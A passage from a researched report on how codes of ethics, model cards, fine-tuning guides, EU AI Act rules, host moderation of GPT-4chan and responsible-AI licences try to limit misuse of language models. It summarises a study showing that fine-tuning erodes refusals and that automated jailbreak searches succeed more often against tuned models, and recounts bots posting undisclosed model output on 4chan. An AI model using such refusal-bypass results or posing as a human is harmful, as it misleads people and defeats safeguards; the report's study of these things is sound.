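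ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, a conference on language processing, would publish completed checklists alongside accepted papers. Other researchers can then compare an author's answers with the code and data. This gives authors a reason to answer carefully, provided that somebody reads the appendix.

### The case for codes

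Defenders of codes of ethics can accept all these results and still argue that researchers have measured the wrong thing. In the ACM experiment, each participant decided alone, immediately after reading, but a code may influence decisions mainly through other people and over a longer time.

A code of ethics can help someone who already objects. McNamara and colleagues note that engineers at Volkswagen raised concerns with management about the cheating software but did not take them to the authorities. The engineers already knew something was wrong, but a published professional standard to cite when refusing, and colleagues who recognised it, might have helped them. It is impossible to say whether this would have been enough at Volkswagen, and a vignette with two options and no colleagues cannot test whether such support helps.

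A code also gives an organisation grounds for punishing people. Without one, an expelled member or a rejected author can fairly complain that nobody had stated the rule. The organisation still has to be willing to act, and NeurIPS rejected only five papers on ethical grounds in two years. The organisers of the 2021 ethics review defended this restraint, saying they wanted to educate authors and prompt reflection, not to police submissions.

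Teachers and employers can also build courses around a code, and its influence may appear years later in people who no longer remember the wording. Deng and colleagues found that many practitioners in the United States and Britain first became aware of responsible AI through company policies and public discussion, while practitioners elsewhere often mentioned regulation or their government's principles. These recollections are weak evidence of cause and effect, but they suggest that official statements can shape what a profession pays attention to. In NC State's news release *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, Murphy-Hill, one of the researchers behind the ACM experiment, said that keeping a robust, up-to-date code was still admirable.

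Researchers could test these arguments by following organisations that adopt a code and similar ones that have none, and comparing how often employees refuse a task or report a problem.

For publicly released fine-tuning code, the defence applies best to users who work in an organisation. An engineer who is uneasy about a project can show a manager that the code's developers asked people not to use it that way, and a company that cares about its reputation may listen. Someone who downloads the same script anonymously at home has no such support, so the request works only if reading it changes that person's decision. The ACM experiment and the cheating replication tested for that effect and did not find it.

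## Model cards and fine-tuning guides: advice for users who want to follow it

The experiments on codes of ethics tested whether a text can change what people choose to do. Technical documentation can more easily help readers like the hospital team that wants help with discharge letters, because they already want a safe model. They need to know what can go wrong and how to check for it.

### What a useful guide contains

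Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and Hugging Face adopted the idea across its site. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) notes that the site displays each model's README under the label "Model Card".

Unlike a model card, a guide to fine-tuning code cannot include test results for the user's model, because that model does not exist yet. The guide has to explain what the training procedure tends to do to a model, and how users can test the one they end up with.

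A fine-tuning guide should start with the uses its author intended and has tried, for example summarising English court rulings with models of up to 8 billion weights. Someone who wants to summarise Polish medical notes can then see that the author has not tested the code for this. The data requirements should cover the format, the rough number of examples and anything to remove, such as patients' names, which a model may later repeat.

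Known failures are the most valuable part of a model card or fine-tuning guide, and the author should pair each one with a test to run after training. The author should also give a contact address and ask users to include the base model, the dataset, the settings and an example of the problem in any report.

Many guides fall short in the wording of individual entries. Here is a weak entry on safety:

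> Fine-tuning may affect the safety of the model. Please test thoroughly and use responsibly.

This is true, but the hospital team still does not know which test to run, what result should worry them, or whether they could have avoided the problem by training the model differently. The author needs experimental evidence to write a better entry.

### Advice backed by an experiment

Fine-tuning a chat model, even on harmless data, can weaken the safety training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, looked for a remedy that a well-meaning developer could apply.

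"Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning: The Crucial Role of Prompt Templates" found that how safe a model remains after fine-tuning depends heavily on the prompt template, the fixed text that a developer's software wraps around each question before the model receives it. A template can include a safety prompt, a paragraph telling the model to be helpful while avoiding unsafe answers. Developers commonly use the same template during fine-tuning and afterwards, because a model tends to perform best on inputs that resemble its training data.

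In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They then sent it DirectHarm4, their own set of 400 blunt requests for harmful help, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The last column of the table gives the share of answers graded 5. The results for fine-tuned models are averages of three training runs.

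| Template in fine-tuning | Template in use | Maths problems solved | Very harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3% | 2.75% |
| No fine-tuning | With safety prompt | 6.5% | 0% |
| Plain | Plain | 33.4% | 11.0% |
| With safety prompt | With safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Plain | With safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

The model that had the safety prompt during both fine-tuning and testing gave very harmful answers to about 72 of the 400 requests. This is worse than using no safety prompt, which a careful developer would probably not expect. Leaving the prompt out of the training data and adding it afterwards reduced the number to about 4, but lowered the maths score by 3.5 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues call this method "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing".

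They suspect that a model that has learned a habit of complying from its training examples is most likely to show it when a request has the same format as those examples. Changing the format would then weaken the habit. But they say they do not yet understand the mechanism well.

The method also worked on other models and data. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, again fine-tuned on GSM8K, it cut the share of very harmful answers to 4.5%, from 27% when the safety prompt was used throughout, and maths accuracy barely changed. The original GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same prompt was still safer, at 0.75%. For Llama 2-Chat fine-tuned on OpenOrca, a general collection of questions and answers, the share fell from 21.5% to 2.5%, though this comes from a single run. Fine-tuning on ChatDoctor, a dataset of medical conversations, did less damage, and the share fell from 3.75% to 1.5%. Results for Mistral 7B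 Instruct were similar.

Switching to a different safety prompt after training did not work as well. Models that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned with one safety prompt remained noticeably less safe when used with another.

The choice of safety test matters too. The version of Llama that used the plain template throughout gave very harmful answers to 11% of the DirectHarm4 requests, but to only 0.26% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, an older and widely used test. A team that ran only AdvBench would have concluded that its model was safe.

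Another common remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483, and very harmful answers to both sets of requests fell almost to zero. They also wrote 100 requests that began like a maths problem. In one, Billy works out how many packs of beer to buy for a party, then wants a social media post urging his friends to turn it into a drunk-driving competition. Even with the added refusals, the model that had the safety prompt during both training and use gave very harmful answers to 12 of the 100. Using the prompt only after training reduced this to 4.

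With these results, the author of a guide could replace the weak entry with something like this:

> Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model answer harmful requests. Fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat (7B) on school maths problems, with the same safety prompt during training and afterwards, raised very harmful answers from 0% to 18% of 400 test requests. We recommend leaving the safety prompt out of your training data and adding it when you deploy the model. Before release, we also recommend testing both the original model and yours on DirectHarm4 and on some harmful requests written in the style of your own data, using the exact prompt your users will get. If your model does worse than the original, we advise finding out why before you release it. We have not tested this advice on models newer than Llama 2.

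The hospital team could follow this advice in an afternoon, but it would still need to know the limits. Lyu and colleagues assumed that the developer controls the template and that outsiders can only send in questions. If the team published its weights, anyone who downloaded them could leave out the safety prompt.

Determined attackers also do better against a fine-tuned model. Lyu and colleagues used an automated method that searches for wording to get past a model's refusals. It succeeded with 15% of requests against the fine-tuned model with the recommended combination of templates, compared with 2% against the original model with the same safety prompt. All the models they tested date from 2023, so anyone writing a guide for a newer model should repeat the comparison before passing on the advice.

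### How many models have documentation

Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, counted 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 42.8% had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Models with a card therefore averaged about 13 times as many downloads as those without.

However, a card can be nearly empty. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 models that were on Hugging Face and ready to use in June 2024. They ignored placeholder text such as "More information needed", which some training tools write into new cards automatically. Only 15.9% of the models came with any evaluation, and only 2.2% with any documentation of risks or limitations.

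*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found much better documentation than Chakraborti and colleagues did, but it looked only at models that had cards, while they also counted the many that have none. Of the 100 Hugging Face model cards it reviewed, over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, and roughly 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses.

Most of the work of writing model cards falls on people with little help. Individuals had contributed about 88% of the models in the larger study, and 86% of those projects had received no outside contributions through the site's system for proposing changes. Hugging Face's guidelines for model cards divide the work among developers, managers and experts on social effects, but a hobbyist has to fill all three roles. In an internal study by Hugging Face, respondents found the section on risks the longest and hardest to complete.

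Chakraborti and colleagues also examined which models have documented risks, using 7,092 models with public training data. After adjusting for size, popularity and type of developer, they found that the odds of having a risk section were about 2.5 times as high for models with a reported evaluation as for those without one. Medical models were no more likely than others to have a risk section, even though their mistakes can hurt people.

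But competition seems to discourage developers from documenting risks. Among 789 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by test scores, each standard deviation increase in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of documented risks. This is a correlation, and the developers of high-scoring models may differ in other ways. Still, it is consistent with the worry that developers competing for a high rank have little reason to write about their models' faults.

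Developers who release fine-tuning code could have it complete more of the model card automatically. A tool that writes placeholder text into a card can also fill in the base model, the dataset and the template. It could even run a safety test after training and record the score, so that users who would never write a risk section would publish a useful one by default.

### Whether anyone reads it

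None of these counts measures whether people read the cards. Liang and colleagues came closest to testing whether cards have an effect. They wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate correlation with higher weekly downloads. A better card may help people find a model or feel confident enough to try it, but they can do both without reading about its limitations. The download figures also don't show whether anyone used the model differently.

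Many downloads happen without anyone reading the model card, because programs can load models by name, as they do with CTRL. Hugging Face could compare page views with downloads, which would at least give an upper limit on the number of readers. Researchers could also record which sections developers open and for how long, as McNamara and colleagues did with the ACM code.

Researchers can more easily check whether people follow advice if the advice is specific. Some developers publish their training settings along with their models, so a researcher could count how many left the safety prompt out of training before and after a guide recommended doing so, but "use responsibly" is too vague for a similar check.

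### When the EU AI Act makes documentation a duty

In the European Union, some developers must write documentation. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

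Providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also tell businesses that build on the model what tasks it is intended for, what its acceptable-use policy is, how to integrate it and where its data came from. A careful author would put much of this in a guide anyway.

The duties attach to models, so a person who publishes only a fine-tuning script should not acquire them. Someone who runs the script and publishes the resulting weights might, but the Act does not specify when. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, people who modify somebody else's model become the provider of a new one only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission, which enforces this part of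 the Act, treats using more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or word fragment). For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, that makes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

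and a third of this is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning all the weights on 10 million tokens takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

which is 500,000 times below the threshold. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so what counts is the amount of text. The developer would have to fine-tune on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, and on more still with LoRA, which needs fewer operations per token.

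Developers do not always disclose how much computation they used. If the person modifying the model can neither find out nor estimate the figure, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that it classes as posing systemic risk. The fine-tuning run in the example would still use only about 1/70,000 of the lower threshold.

Anyone whose modification meets the Commission's criterion has to document only the modification and the new data, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties for such models also apply. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking".

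The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

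The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. It did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. Article 53 of the amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke as *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still contains the documentation duties and the exemption for open-source models. The one-third rule appears only in the guidelines, so the Commission could change it without new legislation. The Commission has said that its approach may change as technology develops.

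Computation is a questionable measure of how much a model has changed. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that the Act's computation thresholds may quickly become a poor guide to risk as fine-tuning and smaller specialised models improve. In the Llama experiment, for example, fine-tuning on a few thousand maths problems raised the share of very harmful answers from 0% to 18%, using a tiny fraction of the computation that trained the original model. Under these rules, the person who publishes such a model has no duty to tell anyone about the change.

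An alternative is to measure changes in behaviour. An external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, considers doing this by comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the original and modified models. It finds that a threshold is also hard to set here, because someone must decide how much change makes a new model. A rule based on computation at least lets developers work out before training whether their modified model will count as new.

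A fine-tuner can also acquire duties under the Act regardless of how much computation they use. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in recruitment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that repurposing a system for a high-risk area can trigger new obligations. A company that fine-tunes a general chatbot to rank job applicants could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the training takes only an hour on one machine. The Digital Omnibus has postponed most of these obligations until 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as machinery until 2 August 2028.

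### Use restrictions and the open-source exemption

Under the Act, providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for businesses that build on the model, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still have to adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content. The exemptions do not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

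To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish information on how to use the model. The European Commission requires this information to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations, so a provider who uploads weights with a blank model card would not qualify.

The licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and licences that require extra permission once a product has a certain number of users. It does allow a licence to restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria.

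A model whose licence contains behavioural-use clauses can therefore count as open source under the AI Act, even though it does not meet the Open Source Definition. Whether it does depends heavily on how the clauses are worded. A licence that bans using the model to help build explosives would probably qualify. The Do No Harm License might not, because it excludes whole categories of organisation based on how they earn their income.

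Providers may verify users for safety and security without losing the exemption, as long as they do not unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. But if they require personal data in exchange for access and use it for anything beyond the model's security, the Commission treats this like charging a price, and they lose the exemption. A company that requires users to sign up before downloading its weights and passes their addresses to its sales team would have to write the full documentation.

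## GPT-4chan (2022): warnings by the author, action by the platform

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned a language model on posts from a hateful message board and used it to run bots there. He then published the model with an honest model card that warned against deploying it, although he had already misused it in that way himself. Hugging Face, which hosted the model, at first left it up, then blocked all downloads within days.

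### The bots, the release and the warning

Kilcher started from GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. He trained it on a published dataset of posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The dataset covers three and a half years and contains 134.5 million posts, according to Mellor's *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (2022). The copy of the model card in GPT-3 Demo's *GPT-4chan* shows that he made one pass through the data, following GPT-J's fine-tuning guide. He needed an open-weight model because the guardrails on OpenAI's GPT-3 would have prevented this, as the graduate student Kathryn Cramer pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022).

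Ten bots then posted about 30,000 messages on /pol/ over two 24-hour periods, or about one every six seconds. Mellor puts this at 10% of all posts on the board. Kilcher did not tell users that they were reading a machine's output, and some suspected that a government agent or a team of people was behind the posts.

Kilcher published a video about the project on 3 June 2022. The table draws on The Gradient, an online AI magazine, and Kilcher's Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*.

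| Part of the project | What Kilcher did with it |
|---|---|
| Trained weights | Released on Hugging Face |
| Online demonstration | Released on Hugging Face and on his own website |
| Code for running the model on a server | Released |
| Model card and benchmark results | Released |
| Training data | Linked to; other researchers had already published it |
| Code for the 4chan bots | Held back |
| Records of the bots' conversations | Held back, but researchers could ask for them |

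Kilcher told The Verge (*YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile*, 2022) that the bot code was "engineering-wise the hard part". The Verge noted that anyone with coding knowledge could still have rebuilt the bots from what he did release.

Boing Boing's *AI text generator trained on 4chan* (2022) quotes the warning on the demonstration page: "This thing is vile." In the model card, Kilcher wrote that the model was very likely to produce racism, antisemitism and other hate speech. He advised against deploying it in the real world unless people understood its behaviour well and enforced strict limits on the deployment's scope, impact and duration.

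By then Kilcher's own deployment was over. He could have argued that it met some of these conditions, since he told Vice that he had limited the time and the number of posts. But he had not understood the model well enough to prevent the empty messages that exposed the bots. The model had learned to leave out text from users who posted only a picture, but the bots could not post pictures. Someone planning a similar stunt could have read the card's conditions as permission.

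The warning probably had no legal force. The archive entry for Kilcher's *GPT-4chan Model* (2022), a copy that another user uploaded, lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. If Kilcher chose that licence himself, his warning had the same legal standing as Salesforce's request in the CTRL README.

### Hugging Face changes its mind

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release. The Gradient quotes Lewis Tunstall, who worked at Hugging Face, as saying that the company's gating feature was not ready and that it should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. Hugging Face also had no content policy. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023), a study of how model-hosting sites moderate uploads, found that the company's terms of service let it remove anything at its sole discretion but gave almost no guidance on which models it would remove.

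Three days after the model went online, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained the company's initial decision in KCramer's *Decision to Post*, a discussion thread on the model's page. He said Hugging Face would leave the model up because the card and the video contained clear warnings about its problems, but would disable the demonstration to avoid making the model easier to use.

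Delangue called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but thought the model was useful. In his view, researchers could use it to see what 4chan data does to a language model and compare the result with GPT-3. He also thought it might draw attention to the risks and could help people study parts of the web that had already ended up in other models' training data.

Other users in the thread thought the company had disabled the wrong thing. One argued that the main danger came from people who downloaded the model and automated it, as Kilcher had done, rather than from visitors who generated one message at a time. Another wanted the weights removed because people had already downloaded them more than a thousand times. Several asked Hugging Face to block access at least until it could gate the model.

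Delangue had said that the company was prioritizing gating "for ethical reasons". On 7 June it released a rushed first version of the gate and enabled it for GPT-4chan. When a user complained in KCramer's thread that the model no longer loaded, another replied with links to copies elsewhere. The archive entry for one copy is timed at 01:56 that day, and Delangue wrote that his Paris team had started work on the gate when they woke up, so the copy was probably public before the gate existed.

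Hugging Face then blocked all downloads, as Delangue confirmed to Vice. In mid-June it announced that the block would stay. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan the worst AI ever* reports that the company kept the block because it could not find a licence or a gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

This was a much stricter test than Delangue's original one, which was whether the model was useful to researchers. It still was, but the company now wanted assurance that nobody would use it for anything else, and hardly any downloadable model could meet that requirement.

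The Gradient counted over 1,400 downloads before the block. The number of people who got the model may be lower, since one person can download it several times, or higher, since people can pass on copies.

### The dispute over harm

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, led the criticism. She saw nothing wrong with training a model on 4chan posts and testing it, but objected to unrestricted downloads after its author had used it to post tens of thousands of abusive messages on a forum popular with teenagers. She proposed the system that medical researchers use for sensitive data, in which applicants register, describe their planned research and sign an agreement. For MIMIC, a collection of patient records, they must also pass a course in research ethics.

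Oakden-Rayner also wanted Hugging Face to set up an ethics review, because it was the "model custodian" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*). A review would have given the decision to someone other than the person who wanted to publish.

Such rules constrain an anonymous hobbyist, who has no career at stake, less than a medical researcher. They would also have had to cover the training data to be fully effective. The Gradient notes that the dataset remained public, and so did GPT-J, so a skilled person could have repeated the fine-tuning. But the project had taken Kilcher about three months, and people who downloaded his weights could skip much of that work.

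Kilcher replied in the thread by asking for a concrete harm that came from access to GPT-4chan and would not be possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He told Vice that the model was unsuitable for a hate campaign because it was hard to make it say anything targeted. He also argued that he had not made automated posting easier, since most websites require a login and even 4chan had eventually blocked him.

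Nobody produced the example Kilcher asked for. The news reports from June 2022 do not describe a hate campaign that used a downloaded copy, although it would be hard to trace anonymous posts to a particular model. He was also right that a crude spammer did not need GPT-4chan.

But his test required a harm that no other tool could cause, and a release can do damage by making a harm easier to cause. The Gradient argued that GPT-4chan reduced the work of building a hate-speech bot because the model already wrote in the right style. Kilcher conceded that the effect of releasing more information is "never exactly zero" but doubted that it was significant here. His comparison with a list of swear words also fits badly with his own video, in which he praised the model for responding to context and talking coherently about events after its training data ended. The model's posts kept 4chan users arguing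 about who was behind them, which a list of swear words could not have done.

The argument was also about the model's research value. Kilcher and Delangue both pointed out that GPT-4chan beat GPT-3 and GPT-J on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The Gradient replied that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. Almost any training that erased some of what a model had learned would therefore have raised its score towards chance.

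A later model supports this explanation. *Yotsuba*, frzr-labs' remake of GPT-4chan, uses a cleaned version of the same dataset and a newer base model, Qwen 2.5. Its TruthfulQA score fell from 56.33 to 48.54 after training on the 4chan posts. Kilcher's result exposed a weakness in the benchmark, as he later said he had intended, but other researchers could have checked the result without a public download.

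On 21 June the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a letter condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. Unlike Oakden-Rayner, Liang and Reich did not ask for access controls. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it, but criticised Kilcher for posting GPT-4chan's output under false pretences. Some people objected to the letter as mob behaviour towards one person. Hugging Face had blocked the model before the letter circulated, so any effect of the letter would have been on what other developers did next.

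### What a host can do

Kilcher's warning worked only if readers chose to follow it. Hugging Face could act without their agreement because it hosted the files. Gorwa and Veale describe measures a host can take short of removing a model. It can switch off the demonstration or one-click deployment tools, require a login, keep the model out of rankings and search results, or make people accept a contract before they download it.

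Gorwa and Veale are sceptical about this last measure. Hosts do not check the contact details people give, so a gate may be mere "friction theatre".

A host must also decide which models to act against. Gorwa and Veale distinguish between judging a model by its intended uses, by misuse that has already happened, and by what it could be used for. GPT-4chan was an unusually easy case because its author had published a video of the misuse. Hosts usually know little more than what the uploader writes in the model card, and an uploader with bad intentions can leave things out. In 2023 Civitai, a site for image models, promised human review of new images from models marked as depicting a real person, but it relied on uploaders to do the marking, and those who wanted to make abusive images had good reason to leave their models unmarked.

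A host can also enforce terms that an author would probably never take to court. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently simulated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited the licence of the software behind it, whose developers had banned its use for political activities. It is unclear whether they had complained. GitHub received a request in 2021 to remove similar projects under Chinese law, but appears to have refused to remove them worldwide.

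The singing model was probably satire, which many countries protect. A host used a vague clause that would achieve little in a lawsuit as grounds for removing political speech. Gorwa and Veale argue that when platforms enforce licences, the licences are just "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable forms of content moderation".

Removing a model from a platform does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. GitHub took down versions of the DeepNude app in 2019, but Gorwa and Veale still found several on the site in autumn 2023. Hugging Face could only offer more advice to people who already had GPT-4chan, through a notice on the blocked page stating that deliberately generating hate speech, spam or harassment on websites that prohibit bots is a misuse of the model. The site receiving the posts can then do more than the model's host, because it can block the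 account, as 4chan did with Kilcher.

### Policy and gating in 2026

Hugging Face published a content policy in August 2022, but it still contained no principles for judging models. In June 2023 the company replaced it with a policy that restricted hate speech, harassment and other listed material in both models and comments. Staff would also consider where a model came from and how people had used it. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), Hugging Face described consent as a core value. Kilcher's bots would have counted against his model under these rules, because 4chan's users had not agreed to take part.

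Hugging Face's content policy is part of its terms of service, so people accept it by using the site, according to *Content Policy Incorporated into Terms of Service* from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. As of May 2026, Hugging Face could remove content and suspend accounts, and users could complain about its decisions, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Before uploading anything that others could use to generate child sexual abuse material or terrorist propaganda, users must take steps to reduce that risk.

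Hugging Face also reserves the right to act against models outside its listed categories if developments in AI create new risks, according to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*. This lets it respond to unforeseen cases, such as GPT-4chan in 2022, but gives developers little idea of what it might remove.

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, so moderation still depends heavily on somebody noticing a harmful one. Under the procedure in Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, much like the one about GPT-4chan. Other researchers can contribute to the discussion, but it may also lead people to the model.

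The gate that Hugging Face released in a hurry in June 2022 is now a standard feature. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the gate is off by default and the model's author can turn it on. Users must then share their username and email address with the author to get access. Approval is automatic unless the author chooses to review requests manually, and the author can revoke a user's access later.

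This suits a cautious author who wants to know who is using a model, but it doesn't restrain one who wants as many downloads as possible. The company would still have to step in for a release like Kilcher's.

Yotsuba's developers gate access to the model much as Oakden-Rayner proposed. They promise to give access only to researchers, institutions and safety teams whose legitimacy they can verify, and their licence forbids showing the model's output to anyone who has not consented. But they offer a public demonstration on their own website. In 2022, Hugging Face instead closed GPT-4chan's demonstration and left the weights available. Withholding the weights protects better against automated abuse, because whoever runs a demonstration can limit how much text each visitor generates.

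Other developers still rely on brief advice. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, a user called v2ray announced models trained on 4chan boards other than /pol/, and asked people to use them only for research and to moderate the output before posting it. The smaller model, *GPT4chan-8B*, has an MIT licence, which contains neither condition.

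## Responsible AI Licences: use restrictions in a contract, and whether courts would enforce them

A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) puts limits like v2ray's into the licence, so a user who ignores them breaches its terms. It is doubtful whether a court would enforce those terms, especially against a user who has only downloaded the weights.

### The terms of BLOOM's licence

BigScience (2022), an international research collaboration, wrote one of the first RAILs, for its 176-billion-weight language model BLOOM. The licence opens with a grant about as broad as Apache 2.0's. Anyone may copy, change and distribute the model, its derivatives and the accompanying code for free, and the permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable".

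An attachment to the licence lists 13 uses that people must agree to avoid. Some are illegal almost everywhere, such as exploiting children, but others are lawful in many places, such as giving medical advice or predicting whether somebody will commit fraud. According to an article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, BigScience drew the list from BLOOM's model card, its participants' opinions, scientific evidence and a draft of the EU AI Act.

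The flow-down clause requires users to pass on the restrictions. The *FAQ* of the RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, gives the example of a company that fine-tunes a model into a commercial chatbot. The tuned model is a derivative, so the company must include the restrictions in its contracts with customers as "an enforceable provision". It must also give recipients a copy of the licence and mark the files it changed, but it can still charge money and add its own terms. BigScience's definition of a derivative even includes a different model trained to imitate BLOOM using text that BLOOM generated.

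These restrictions apply to the model and its derivatives, but not the code. BigScience released the resources for developing BLOOM under Apache 2.0, and the flow-down clause expressly exempts the accompanying scripts. In *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the RAIL Initiative calls this a meaningful difference from ordinary software licensing.

The licence has no general termination clause. Users who file certain patent lawsuits lose their patent permission, but no clause expressly ends a person's right to copy BLOOM if they use it for harassment. BigScience does reserve the right to restrict such use "remotely or otherwise", but this would be hard to do when the copy is on somebody else's computer.

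The same paragraph requires licensees to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the model. BigScience intended this for serious failures, but some developers feared they would have to adopt every update, even a worse one. Yannic Kilcher proposed a version of the licence without this duty.

### One clause and two uses

The fifth restriction forbids generating or spreading content "in any context" without "expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated". If Kilcher had built his unlabelled 4chan bots on BLOOM, he would clearly have breached it. BigScience would not have to prove that he meant harm or that anyone was harmed.

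But suppose an office worker asks a BLOOM-based assistant for a polite reply to a customer, changes two sentences and sends it. The clause, read literally, forbids this too, because it makes no exception for private messages, harmless content or text that a person has edited. BigScience presumably did not want to prevent such emails, but a cautious company lawyer might still tell employees to label them all or use another model.

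Linguistic steganography, the practice of hiding a secret message in ordinary-looking text so that a censor does not notice it, is a harder case. A label saying that a machine wrote the text would defeat the purpose. In yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion thread that BigScience opened, a researcher called murawaki objected to the clause requiring such labels and warned that it could threaten the whole field if other licences adopted it. A BigScience member promised to discuss the objection. The later CreativeML licence, written for image models such as Stable Diffusion, left the clause out.

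### How many models carry use restrictions

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted licences on Hugging Face up to January 2024 in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). They repeated the count for 1.7 million models in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025). Only about 650,000 of these models had a licence, of which 12.1% had a RAIL and 61.5% had an open-source licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

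| Date | Models with a RAIL | Share of licensed models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | About 79,000 | 12.1% |

McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing. The number of models with these licences did rise, but their share of all licensed models halved because the total nearly quadrupled in the same period. The two studies may have grouped licences slightly differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

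The figures are also a poor measure of how many developers wanted a RAIL. In the earlier study, image generators had a RAIL more often than any other type of model, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Anyone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and publishes the result has to keep its restrictions. Many of the 41,700 models probably have a RAIL only because their developers followed the flow-down clause or copied the licence label from the original model.

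Some developers chose these licences deliberately. Four who had released well-known projects under them told McDuff and colleagues that they wanted to share their work but worried about how it might be used. One had considered adapting an existing licence but lacked the expertise and resources. A roboticist needed terms about physical destruction, which other licences did not contain.

McDuff and colleagues built a website that generates a licence with 10 compulsory restrictions and up to 15 optional ones. Between March 2024 and May 2025, users created 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code, whereas earlier licences with use restrictions had mostly covered models. Users chose the fewest restrictions when they were licensing source code alone. The most popular type allowed only research. These users had sought out a tool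 for restricting use, so their choices do not show what most developers want.

McDuff and colleagues list Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and DeepSeek's V2 and V3 among the large model families with use restrictions in May 2025. They list Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and IBM's Granite as open source. A family's licence can change between releases. DeepSeek, for example, had already published R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025. Anyone who fine-tunes a model therefore needs to check the licence of the exact version they downloaded.

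### Whether copyright protects weights

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) examines whether American courts would enforce these terms. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. They urge developers not to rely much on such licences, because a lawsuit could fail at several points.

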